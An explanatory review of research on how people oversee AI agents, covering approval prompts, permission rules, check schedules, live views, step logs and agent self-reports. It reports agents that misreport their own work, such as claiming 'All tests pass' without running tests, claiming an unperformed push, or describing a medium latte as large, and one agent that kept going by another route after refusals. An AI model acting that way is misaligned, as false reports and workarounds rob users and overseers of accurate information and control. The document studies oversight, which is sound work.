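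Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit he had meant to set. If the clerk refuses to let the agent email an employee about a missing receipt, the agent might reasonably message the employee's manager instead, even though the clerk wanted nobody contacted. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

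### What to put in the prompt

A user who does read a prompt needs enough information to judge the action. Suppose the clerk has told the agent to send the travel agency only the total for each trip, and the agent later asks to send it payments.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent copied employees' bank details into the file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts for situations like this. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the original instructions and a full log of earlier steps.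 The fourth presented the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

| | Short description | Exact details | Instructions and full log | Statement of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests denied (catch rate) | 45.0% | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Harmless requests denied (false alarm rate) | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
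| Discrimination index d' | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 23 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 27 | 32 | 44 | 43 |

More informative prompts made people somewhat more willing to refuse, but the d' values, calculated here from the published counts, suggest that people also got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The catch rate was 8 points higher with the statement than with the log, but the uncertainty range includes no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement.

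The improvement took time and effort. At 50 prompts a day, the clerk would spend about 14 minutes reading short descriptions and 28 minutes reading statements of the effect. People would also probably catch fewer unsafe requests in ordinary use than in this experiment, where they judged only 12 requests and half were unsafe. A detailed prompt therefore makes most sense for a few actions, such as sending files outside the company.

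The statement also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues used separate software to record what the agent had done and based their statement on that record, instead of asking the agent to describe its own action. If asked, an agent that had copied the bank details by mistake might describe the file as "trip totals".

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could answer many prompts at once by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by announcing publicly that the user was travelling or reading the user's bank transactions.

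One group approved every action. Another had a language model review the actions and pass doubtful ones to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones. The third wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. They blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% for people asked to approve each action and 54% for people with automated review. After statistical adjustment, they trailed the approval group by 20.1 percentage points and the automated review group by 14.5 points, but the second gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

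The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 (81%) to "ask", which made the agent prompt them for approval. They then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in the rules group.

It's unclear why they approved so many. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain the weaker protection overall, because that figure includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had set up rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so asking users about control would not have revealed the problem.

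"Ask" was an understandable choice because three of the four categories included both necessary and unnecessary actions, so a firm rule would sometimes be wrong. "Never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. In the fourth category, private information, "never" would have blocked only unnecessary actions, but participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably save time over a single day if you count the time spent writing the rules. It might save time over several weeks, since people write the rules once. The experiment was also a simulation with nothing at stake, and Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later than the others, although the result was similar without those 19.

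Narrower rules might work better. The clerk could allow emails to the travel agency and choose to be prompted only when the recipient is new. The software could suggest such a rule after the clerk has approved several similar emails, but it shouldn't adopt the rule without asking. As Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference.

### How often the agent should stop

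If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps, a 20-step task has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one mistake. A user who checks only at the end will often have to find the mistake and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking every step avoids this, but the user spends a lot of time confirming that nothing is wrong.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model for choosing a point between these extremes. They first watched eight people supervise agents and noticed a common pattern, which they call Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo. People check whether the result is right. If it isn't, they go through the steps in order until they find the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it and wait while the agent redoes the work from there.

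The model assumes that one mistake spoils every later step and that a check always reveals whether there has been a mistake. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If all steps are alike, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + pʲ⁻ⁱ V(j) + Σ pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ (1 − p) [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

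V(i) = the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks j.

Here p is the chance that the agent gets a step right, c is the time a check takes, d is the time to inspect one step when looking for a mistake, f is the time to explain a correction, and r is the time the agent needs to redo a step. V is zero once the user has verified the last step.

The user always spends c on the check. With probability pʲ⁻ⁱ, everything is right and the agent continues from step j. Otherwise, the user inspects the steps up to the first mistake, at step m, and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. Only the steps before m then count as verified, because the agent may make new mistakes when it redoes the rest.

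For the 20-step task with p = 0.95, suppose a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10, the times Zhou and colleagues used to simulate an image-editing task. The calculation can leave out the time f, which doesn't affect the choice of schedule because the user has to correct every mistake no matter when the checks happen.

If the user first checks after step 5, there is a 77% chance that all five steps are right, in which case the check takes only 10 seconds. If the first mistake was at step 3, the user spends another 9 seconds finding it and waits 30 seconds while the agent redoes steps 3 to 5. The agent then continues with only steps 1 and 2 verified.

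The best schedule can be found by working backwards from the end of the task. With five steps left, one check at the end takes 22.7 seconds on average, including repairs, and any earlier check makes the total longer. With ten steps left, checking after the first five gives the shortest total, 44.9 seconds. Continuing back to the start gives checks after steps 5, 10, 15 and 20.

| When the user checks | Average time for checks and repairs |
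|---|---|
| After every step | 224 seconds |
| After steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 89 seconds |
| Only after step 20 | 156 seconds |

The agent's first run through the steps adds 200 seconds to each total, so the best schedule takes about 19% less time than checking only at the end. The exact positions of the checks hardly matter, since moving the first one to step 4 or step 6 adds less than a second on average. A designer therefore needs only a rough idea of the agent's error rate.

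Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

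The test probably overstates the average saving, because every task in the comparison contained a mistake. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only add time to those. Participants also had good reason to look closely, since six of their seven tasks contained a mistake.

As agents make fewer mistakes, the best schedule has fewer checks. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the model recommended checking almost every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right, but only once, at the end, when it got 99% right. For the 20-step example, 99% accuracy gives two checks, after steps 10 and 20. When mistakes are rare, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

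√(2c / ((1 − p)(d + r))).

This gives a check every 5 to 6 steps at 95% accuracy and about every 12 steps at 99%, so a fivefold drop in the error rate only about doubles the distance between checks. If people use more reliable agents for much longer tasks, they may still face many checks per task. At 99% accuracy, a 200-step task would need about 16 checks.

The model's weakest assumption is that people notice every mistake when they check. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and the earlier vehicle experiments suggest that mistakes are especially easy to miss when automation is usually right. If the clerk catches only some of the mistakes, each check is less useful than the model assumes, and adding more checks could make the clerk pay less attention to each one. The model also counts only time, so it can't be used to decide when to require approval for a payment that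 the company might not get back.

Some mistakes don't affect later steps. If the expense agent misreads the receipt for claim 37, claim 38 is unaffected, and stopping early saves no rework. But the wrong exchange rate affects every foreign claim, so the company could have the agent process a few claims, including a foreign one, and then stop for the clerk to check them before it starts on the rest.

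## Showing the agent's actions, live and in a record

The agent can let the clerk watch it work, or leave a record to read afterwards, instead of stopping for approval. Either seems more reliable than an explanation, because whether an action happened is a matter of fact. But the clerk has to notice one wrong action among hundreds of ordinary ones, and some of what looks like a record is text the model wrote about its own work.

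### What the displays contain

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that works in a web browser, combines most of the usual displays. The user can watch the browser on one side of the screen and read a list of steps on the other. Many steps link to a screenshot, groups of steps collapse into summaries, and the answer appears at the end. Coding agents also offer file differences, which show the lines the agent added and removed.

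| Display | What the expense clerk would see | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | The payment sheet filling up, one amount at a time | The screen itself |
| Step list | "Opened receipt 37", "Entered $212" | A software log, the model's own descriptions or a mixture |
| Screenshots | The sheet after each entry | The screen itself |
| File differences | Every cell that changed, with its old and new values | Software that compares two versions of the file |
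| Self-report | "All 100 claims processed; three had no receipt" | The model |

The step list is the easiest of these to misread, because the model's description of a step can look just like a log entry. One person testing Magentic-UI believed the agent's report that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. Even an accurate log of clicks shows only what the agent tried to do, since a website can fail to respond to a click. File differences show what actually changed and would reveal an edit to a cell that the agent had no reason to touch, but they don't show whether $212 is the right amount.

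### Why people like to see work being done

People may value a live display for reasons other than catching errors. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. When a website showed signs of effort while it searched, people sometimes preferred waiting for the results to getting them instantly, even if the results were identical. The display seems to matter more than the work, since the original experiments found that longer waits added no value when the display stayed the same, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbot response times.

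Later experiments by Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, suggest why. Customers who could see employees at work thought the employees were working harder, appreciated them more and valued the service more. Employees who could see their customers also became more willing to put in effort, which could improve the service itself, but this benefit has no obvious counterpart for an AI agent.

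A live view of the payment sheet could therefore make clerks happier with the agent without making the amounts any more accurate. How strongly this applies to AI agents is uncertain. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) leaves to future research how progress indicators and displays of reasoning affect people's sense of effort and trust. It also points out that a wait may hardly matter to people who do something else while the agent works, and these people wouldn't be watching the live view either.

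### The limits of watching live

Even attentive people find it hard to follow an agent in real time. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), 14 employees of a technology company designed an agent for a coffee chain's website and then tried it out. The screen showed the web page on one side and the agent's messages on the other. Seven participants missed quick or subtle actions and couldn't accurately recall what the agent had done. Seven, including some of the same people, kept pausing the agent to catch up.

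One participant reached the checkout expecting one item in the cart and found four. Another had switched off the markers that showed where the agent was about to click, and didn't notice it adding four croissants. The agent's messages could also mislead users. When one participant asked for a large latte, the agent ordered a medium but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large.

Changing the amount of text didn't solve the problem. One participant had the agent describe everything and found it produced "way too much text". Another showed only action names, then asked for drinks with oat milk and couldn't tell why the agent was opening every section of the menu in turn. These people were testing their own designs, so they probably watched more closely than ordinary customers would.

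*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people supervise an agent on manipulative web pages, such as one with a consent box already ticked or one that added an unrequested item to the shopping cart. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

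Supervising the agent divided participants' attention. Eight people described switching back and forth between the agent's text and the browser, and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One person accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, but later revisited the website and thought the bags might be too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

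Yet they fell for fewer manipulations when supervising. The avoidance rate rose for ten of the 16 types, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Watching may explain little of this improvement, because when the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 types on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

| Average avoidance rate | People alone | People supervising Operator |
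|---|---|---|
| 11 types that Operator avoided unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 types where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

By these averages, which are calculated here from the published rates, most of the improvement was on tasks where the agent asked a question. People also almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. The experiment had no comparison group whose agent never stopped, so it can't separate the benefit of watching from the benefit of being asked. Some of the improvement also came from people giving up on a task when the agent did something unexpected. For the expense clerk, giving up on a claim means working it out by hand.

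People can pause and rewind a recording, but searching it takes time. Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026), in *ReUseIt*, asked six people to find out why an agent had failed to complete three web tasks. Each person had a screen recording and the list of steps the agent was following. They took 14 to 16 minutes for all three tasks, or about five minutes each, and were still unsure of some causes. They at least knew that each task had failed, whereas the clerk doesn't know whether the agent got any particular claim wrong.

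### Why a list of steps hides mistakes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used the standard interface to give the agent three tasks to do at once, and could watch, step in or read the steps afterwards.

| Task | Wrong results, out of those completed |
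|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List a website's tuna appetisers | 5 of 10 |
| Compare the price of annual passes and day tickets at an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Some participants had doubts but decided not to pursue them. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

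Participants found the step list long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else. Eight of the 12 wanted to leave the agent alone and check later. So the researchers tried three shorter summaries, made by hand, with links to marked-up screenshots. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with each summary, and could still see the full step list.

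| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The main actions, joined by arrows | A short text justifying the answer, with links to evidence | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
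| Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The specification looks best on accuracy, but people using it took the longest and went back to the full step list most often. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks could explain part of the difference, and each catch rate rests on only about 23 judgements. The times include thinking aloud.

The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more revealing than the percentages. Six of the 12 said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

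An agent's steps are often logical even when its result is wrong. Suppose the expense agent misreads the date on receipt 37 and so uses the wrong exchange rate. Its list of steps shows that it opened the receipt, converted the currency, applied the hotel limit and entered the amount, as a careful clerk would. If the same four lines accompany all 80 correct amounts and all 20 wrong ones, reading them can't help anyone tell which amounts are wrong. A clerk checking the claim would need to see the date and the rate the agent used, which summaries tend to leave out.

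A list of steps can expose a missing step if the reader knows that the task requires it. One participant rejected an answer because the agent hadn't checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Omissions within a step are harder to spot. In the first study, most of the wrong recipe lists came from runs in which the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section. Its list of steps showed that it had visited the right website, but had no entry to show that it hadn't scrolled down.

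For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full step list. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

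| | Standard step list | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, out of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time, all decisions | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
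| Confidence when people accepted a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Accuracy improved slightly (g = 0.18), and the counts implied by the published averages suggest that the gain came from two fewer false alarms. People caught the same number of errors with either design. They caught them faster (g = −0.65), but saved only 12 seconds over all decisions. With so few participants, the uncertainty ranges for accuracy and for both time differences include zero.

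The change in confidence is more worrying. People who missed an error were more confident with the combined design (g = 0.85), while those who accepted a correct answer were slightly less confident with it. With the standard list, people were about 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but this gap disappeared with the combined design. A clerk who used her doubts to decide which claims to recheck would have lost a useful signal.

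The ticks may be partly responsible for this. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace described it as met, even if that was false, so some of the agent's mistakes appeared as completed checks. Participants also tended to check what was easy. Nine of the 12 checked things like the arithmetic, and participants often missed errors elsewhere in the work.

The study may have understated the design's value. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so the combined design might help more there, or its ticks might mislead more people.

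### What the self-report leaves out

People who don't want to read the steps can read the self-report. The finding by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich that a coding agent's self-report refers to about one action in eleven comes from a measure called omission:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a statement in the self-report matches) / (all logged actions).

The average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a self-report and a log. The measure matches each statement to at most one action, so "I read all 100 receipts" would count as a reference to one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median self-report contained four statements. Even a perfect four-statement report of a 59-action session would have an omission of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The high average therefore mostly reflects how short self-reports are, and the measure can't show whether the missing actions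 mattered.

A high omission rate was also a weak warning sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

False claims in a self-report are probably more dangerous than omissions, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not measure them reliably. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each statement that simple matching rules couldn't settle. This method classed 35.3% of statements as unsupported. When the researchers checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand, they agreed with only 56% (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The model found support too often, for 67% of the statements compared with 36% in the hand check. They therefore drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure.

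In one statement checked by hand, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. A developer who trusted either message would not have checked whether the work had been done.

The researchers also tested whether self-reports drift towards the agent's original plan. Suppose the expense agent plans to read the receipts, look up exchange rates online, fill in the sheet and check the totals. It then reads the receipts and fills in the sheet, but skips the other two steps. Half the planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so the divergence between plan and log is 0.5. If the self-report still mentions all four steps, it matches the plan completely but only half matches the log.

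Subtracting the self-report's match with the log from its match with the plan gives 0.5. A positive number means the self-report is closer to the plan than to the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the median was zero, so self-reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the number rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55.

Some of that rise comes from how the number is calculated. It can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the log contains every planned step in order, anything the self-report shares with the plan is also in the log. The comparison also used only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. However, the language model that extracted the planned steps did reasonably well when checked against hand coding (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). The drift is therefore plausible, but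 probably smaller than the correlation suggests.

An agent that departs from its plan isn't necessarily failing. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had strayed further from its plan. A warning every time the expense agent changed its plan would mostly waste the clerk's time.

Comparing the self-report with the log makes more sense. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking statements about results, such as "all tests pass", when no action in the log could have established them. If the expense agent wrote "I checked every amount against its receipt", the software could add that the agent had opened 61 of the 100 receipts. The clerk would then know which 39 amounts to look at first. The researchers did not test this proposal with users.

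### Designs that helped people find the cause of a failure

Some redesigned records have produced much larger gains than the ones Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching tree. Failed steps appear in red, and clicking a step opens its details. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. They answered half with the tree and half with the plain text log of OpenCode, the coding agent that VibeTrace is built on.

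With the tree, 95% of their answers were right, compared with 76% with the log. They also took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested a structured report on failed coding tasks. The report contains a diagram of what the agent did, a written account of the cause and suggested fixes. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants each examined three failures, one with the raw trace, one with the trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with the structured report.

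| | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying the cause, technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Accuracy in identifying the cause, non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Time to understand, technical | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Time to understand, non-technical | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

More than half of the improvement in accuracy came with the chatbot explanation, which needs no special software. The percentages are uncertain because each comes from ten people who each looked at one failure. Ten answers marked only right or wrong can't produce figures such as 42% and 89%, so the scores presumably include partial credit. The structured report also depends on a language model to sort failures into categories, and the model chose the right one for 26 of 32 failures. The published results don't show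 what readers did when the category was wrong.

These gains are consistent with the disappointing results for Magentic-UI, because the participants had different tasks. Everyone in Joshi's experiment knew that the agent had failed, and their task was to find out why. In the VibeTrace study, people likewise knew from the questions what to look for. With Magentic-UI, people first had to decide whether anything was wrong, as the clerk must with 100 plausible amounts.

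The software is also less able to flag a mistake that triggers no error message. In one session with VibeTrace, the tree showed three red steps. The user opened them and found that the first, a temporary limit on web searches, had done no harm. The other two occurred because the agent had no permission to write files, which explained why it had never produced the web page he wanted. All three had triggered error messages. A misread date on a receipt triggers none, so claim 37 would look no different from the steps that went well.

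A structured record is therefore most useful when somebody has a reason to look at it. If an employee complains about the payment for claim 37, a clerk could use a good one to find the misread date in a minute or two. People seem to use such records this way. Yan and colleagues watched eight experienced users and found that they usually started from the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part and then read the details. They wanted answers to specific questions and rarely tried to reconstruct the whole session.

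VibeTrace also makes mistakes easier to correct, because users can return to an earlier step and restart the agent from there. One user disliked the visual style an agent had chosen for an app. He went back to the point just before the agent started building, asked it to agree on the design with him first, and kept all the earlier planning. The expense clerk could likewise go back to the currency conversion without making the agent read every receipt again.

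Software can check for some mistakes that trigger no error message. Liu and colleagues built an agent that checks the state of a web page at important points, for example whether a date field shows the requested date after the agent has typed it. If a check fails, the agent tries again up to three times, then tells the user where it got stuck and why. The user gets a short list of failed checks instead of a long recording. On 15 types of web task, the agent succeeded 70% of the time with these checks and the accompanying instructions, compared with 24% without them.

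A language model answers each of these checks by looking at a screenshot, so it can pass a page that is wrong. The checks also cover only the conditions that a person or system wrote down. If the agent misread a receipt and entered $212, a check that the payment sheet shows $212 would still pass.

For the expense agent, a useful record would have one line per claim. Each line would show the values that could be wrong (the date, original amount, exchange rate, limit applied and final figure) next to an image of the receipt. Software should fill in as much of the line as it can from the log and the files, and mark receipts that the agent never opened. The clerk can then compare the date on the line with the date on the receipt, which a list of sensible steps would not have prompted her to do.

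## Showing the choices the agent made without instructions

The clerk can catch a misread date by comparing the agent's record with the receipt. But suppose the clerk never said which exchange rate to use, so the agent had to choose. If it converts every foreign amount at the rate on the day of the claim, while the company uses the rate on the day of purchase, the payments will be wrong even if every figure in the record is accurate.

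### Correct for the request, wrong for the user

The teacher who bought aquarium tickets in *Agentic Path Maps* had the same problem. The teacher gave the pupils' ages, expecting children's tickets to be cheaper, but didn't think to say where they lived. Before telling the agent to buy the tickets, the teacher reviewed its actions and confirmed that the price matched the website. Neither check revealed that the agent had assumed all the pupils were state residents.

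Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the agent's price task-valid, because it satisfies the request, but not user-valid, because it doesn't suit these pupils. Making the agent more accurate wouldn't fix this, since it read the website and did the sums correctly, and only the teacher knows where the pupils live.

A complete action trace wouldn't have revealed the problem either. It would show that the agent opened the aquarium's website, found the price for each age group and added up the total. It wouldn't show the price for non-residents, because the agent never looked it up, and a teacher who hadn't thought about residency would have no reason to notice that it was missing.

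Something similar happened in the first Magentic-UI study, in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people compare aquarium passes with day tickets. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state and didn't tick the box on the aquarium's website that gave residents their price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On the website of a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page, the same agent consistently assumed that users were residents. It seems to have done whatever was easiest on each website. A list of the agent's steps wouldn't show that it had left a box empty.

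Checking the agent's sources doesn't solve the problem. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave the complete and incomplete versions to three agents that search the web and write reports. Reports on the incomplete questions covered less of what the original questions asked for, especially when the researchers had removed the scope or replaced technical terms with vague ones. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations supported the claims about as well as they did in reports on the complete questions, so a user who checked every citation would have found little wrong.

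Wen and colleagues also studied what people leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of these agents, and found 176 questions to which the researcher later added missing information. Of these, 45% lacked scope, such as a place or time period, 37% lacked precise terms and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. Three people are too few to give reliable percentages, and the count includes only omissions that somebody eventually noticed.

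### Showing several results instead of one

An Agentic Path Map shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, once the agent has finished. The teacher might see the price for residents next to the price for non-residents. This would bring up residency without the teacher having to think of it or the agent having to stop and ask.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on data analysis, where experts can reach different results from the same data by making different reasonable choices, such as which other factors to account for. Their two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and how the size of a capuchin monkey group affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, they used nine analyses that experts had judged defensible, with results ranging from negative to positive.

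The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. For each question, they gave their best guess and a range of plausible values, looked at the AI's work, and then gave a new guess and range. Everyone answered one question with each kind of display:

- **One path:** a single analysis with its choices, reasons and code. It was always the analysis with the lowest or highest of the nine results.
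- **Several paths:** either three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest results) or all nine, sorted by result, with a grid showing which choices led to each.

| Outcome | Effect size of showing several paths | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Advice on an extreme result | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Distance between the final guess and the middle result | −0.38 | 0.95 standard deviations closer |
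| Width of the plausible range | 0.09 | 2% of the scale wider |
| Review time | 0.96 | 138 seconds longer |
| Load from the difficulty of the material (1 to 9) | 0.40 | 0.67 points higher |
| Load from the presentation (1 to 9) | 0.31 | 0.41 points higher |
| Useful effort to make sense of the material (1 to 9) | 0.17 | 0.18 points higher |

With a drop of 0.28 in the Weight of Advice, someone who would have moved 60% of the way towards an extreme result would move only about 32%. People who saw several paths were therefore less likely to adopt an extreme result just because the agent had produced it. They also spent over two minutes longer reviewing the work and found it more demanding.

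The researchers had also predicted that people would become less certain after seeing analyses that disagreed, but they found little support for this. People changed their best guess, while the range they considered plausible stayed almost the same width, even though some of the analyses pointed in opposite directions. If clerks react the same way, seeing two possible amounts may change which one they choose without making them check whether either is right.

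The size of the benefit depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. The single analysis was always an extreme one, as misleading as a defensible analysis could be. An agent that produced the middle result would have done less harm, and showing alternatives would have helped less. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by removing extreme values of the Weight of Advice. The effect on distance from the middle result was in the same direction, but its uncertainty range just reaches zero.

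More importantly, the experiment didn't test the teacher's problem directly, because participants had no private information, like where the pupils live, that made one analysis right for them. Moving closer to the middle result is sensible when all nine analyses are equally defensible, but a teacher shouldn't settle on a price halfway between the resident and non-resident prices. The experiment shows that seeing alternatives makes people less attached to the agent's choice, which should help the teacher, but it doesn't show that people then pick the option that suits them.

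Showing nine paths had little clear benefit over showing three. People who saw nine put slightly less weight on extreme results (an effect of −0.20) and took about 26 seconds longer, but the uncertainty range for every difference between three and nine included zero. Only 24 people saw each version, so the study could have missed a real difference. Three is still the better starting point, because a longer display should have a clear benefit.

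Few participants thought of alternatives unaided. When the researchers asked what they would do next, six of the 48 named a specific change, such as another factor to include or another statistical model. Ten more wanted to change the factors or the model but didn't say how. One said they were "kind of rusty" at coming up with methods. Telling users to question the agent's assumptions is therefore unlikely to achieve much if they can't think of alternatives.

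Two-thirds of participants preferred seeing several paths, but four looked for the one correct analysis when there wasn't one. One of those four also described choosing the analysis that best matched existing beliefs. In the expense example, a manager who wants to cut costs could similarly choose whichever exchange rate gives the lowest total. Some participants asked the agent to mark the option it recommended. That would make choosing easier, but people might then give the marked option some of the weight they give to a single answer.

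Experts had worked out the analyses in this experiment, but in ordinary use an agent would have to find the alternatives itself and could miss the one that matters. Running every alternative also takes computing time, and there are some the agent can't safely run. It can look up two ticket prices, for example, but it shouldn't buy both sets of tickets so that the teacher can compare them.

### Pointing out choices while the agent works

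Users could correct a choice sooner if they noticed it during the run. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company about what they do while an agent works. All 12 used agents every day.

Participants didn't know how long they would have to wait. One said a task could take "five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and many found the agent's text hard to follow. One participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." Eleven also switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media. Switching often kept them away from their main task longer than they intended, and they lost focus on it.

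The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own chat and follows its work. It lists choices the agent made that the user didn't specify, such as the formula a potluck-planning app uses to decide how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests features to explore, such as tracking allergies. Users can ask Sidecar questions or use it to draft their next instruction, but it can't directly change the agent's work.

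Sixteen other employees tried Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. Each did one task with Sidecar and another without it, spending about 15 minutes on each task. The typical wait was a little over a minute either way.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
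| "I considered alternatives I would not have thought of on my own" (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

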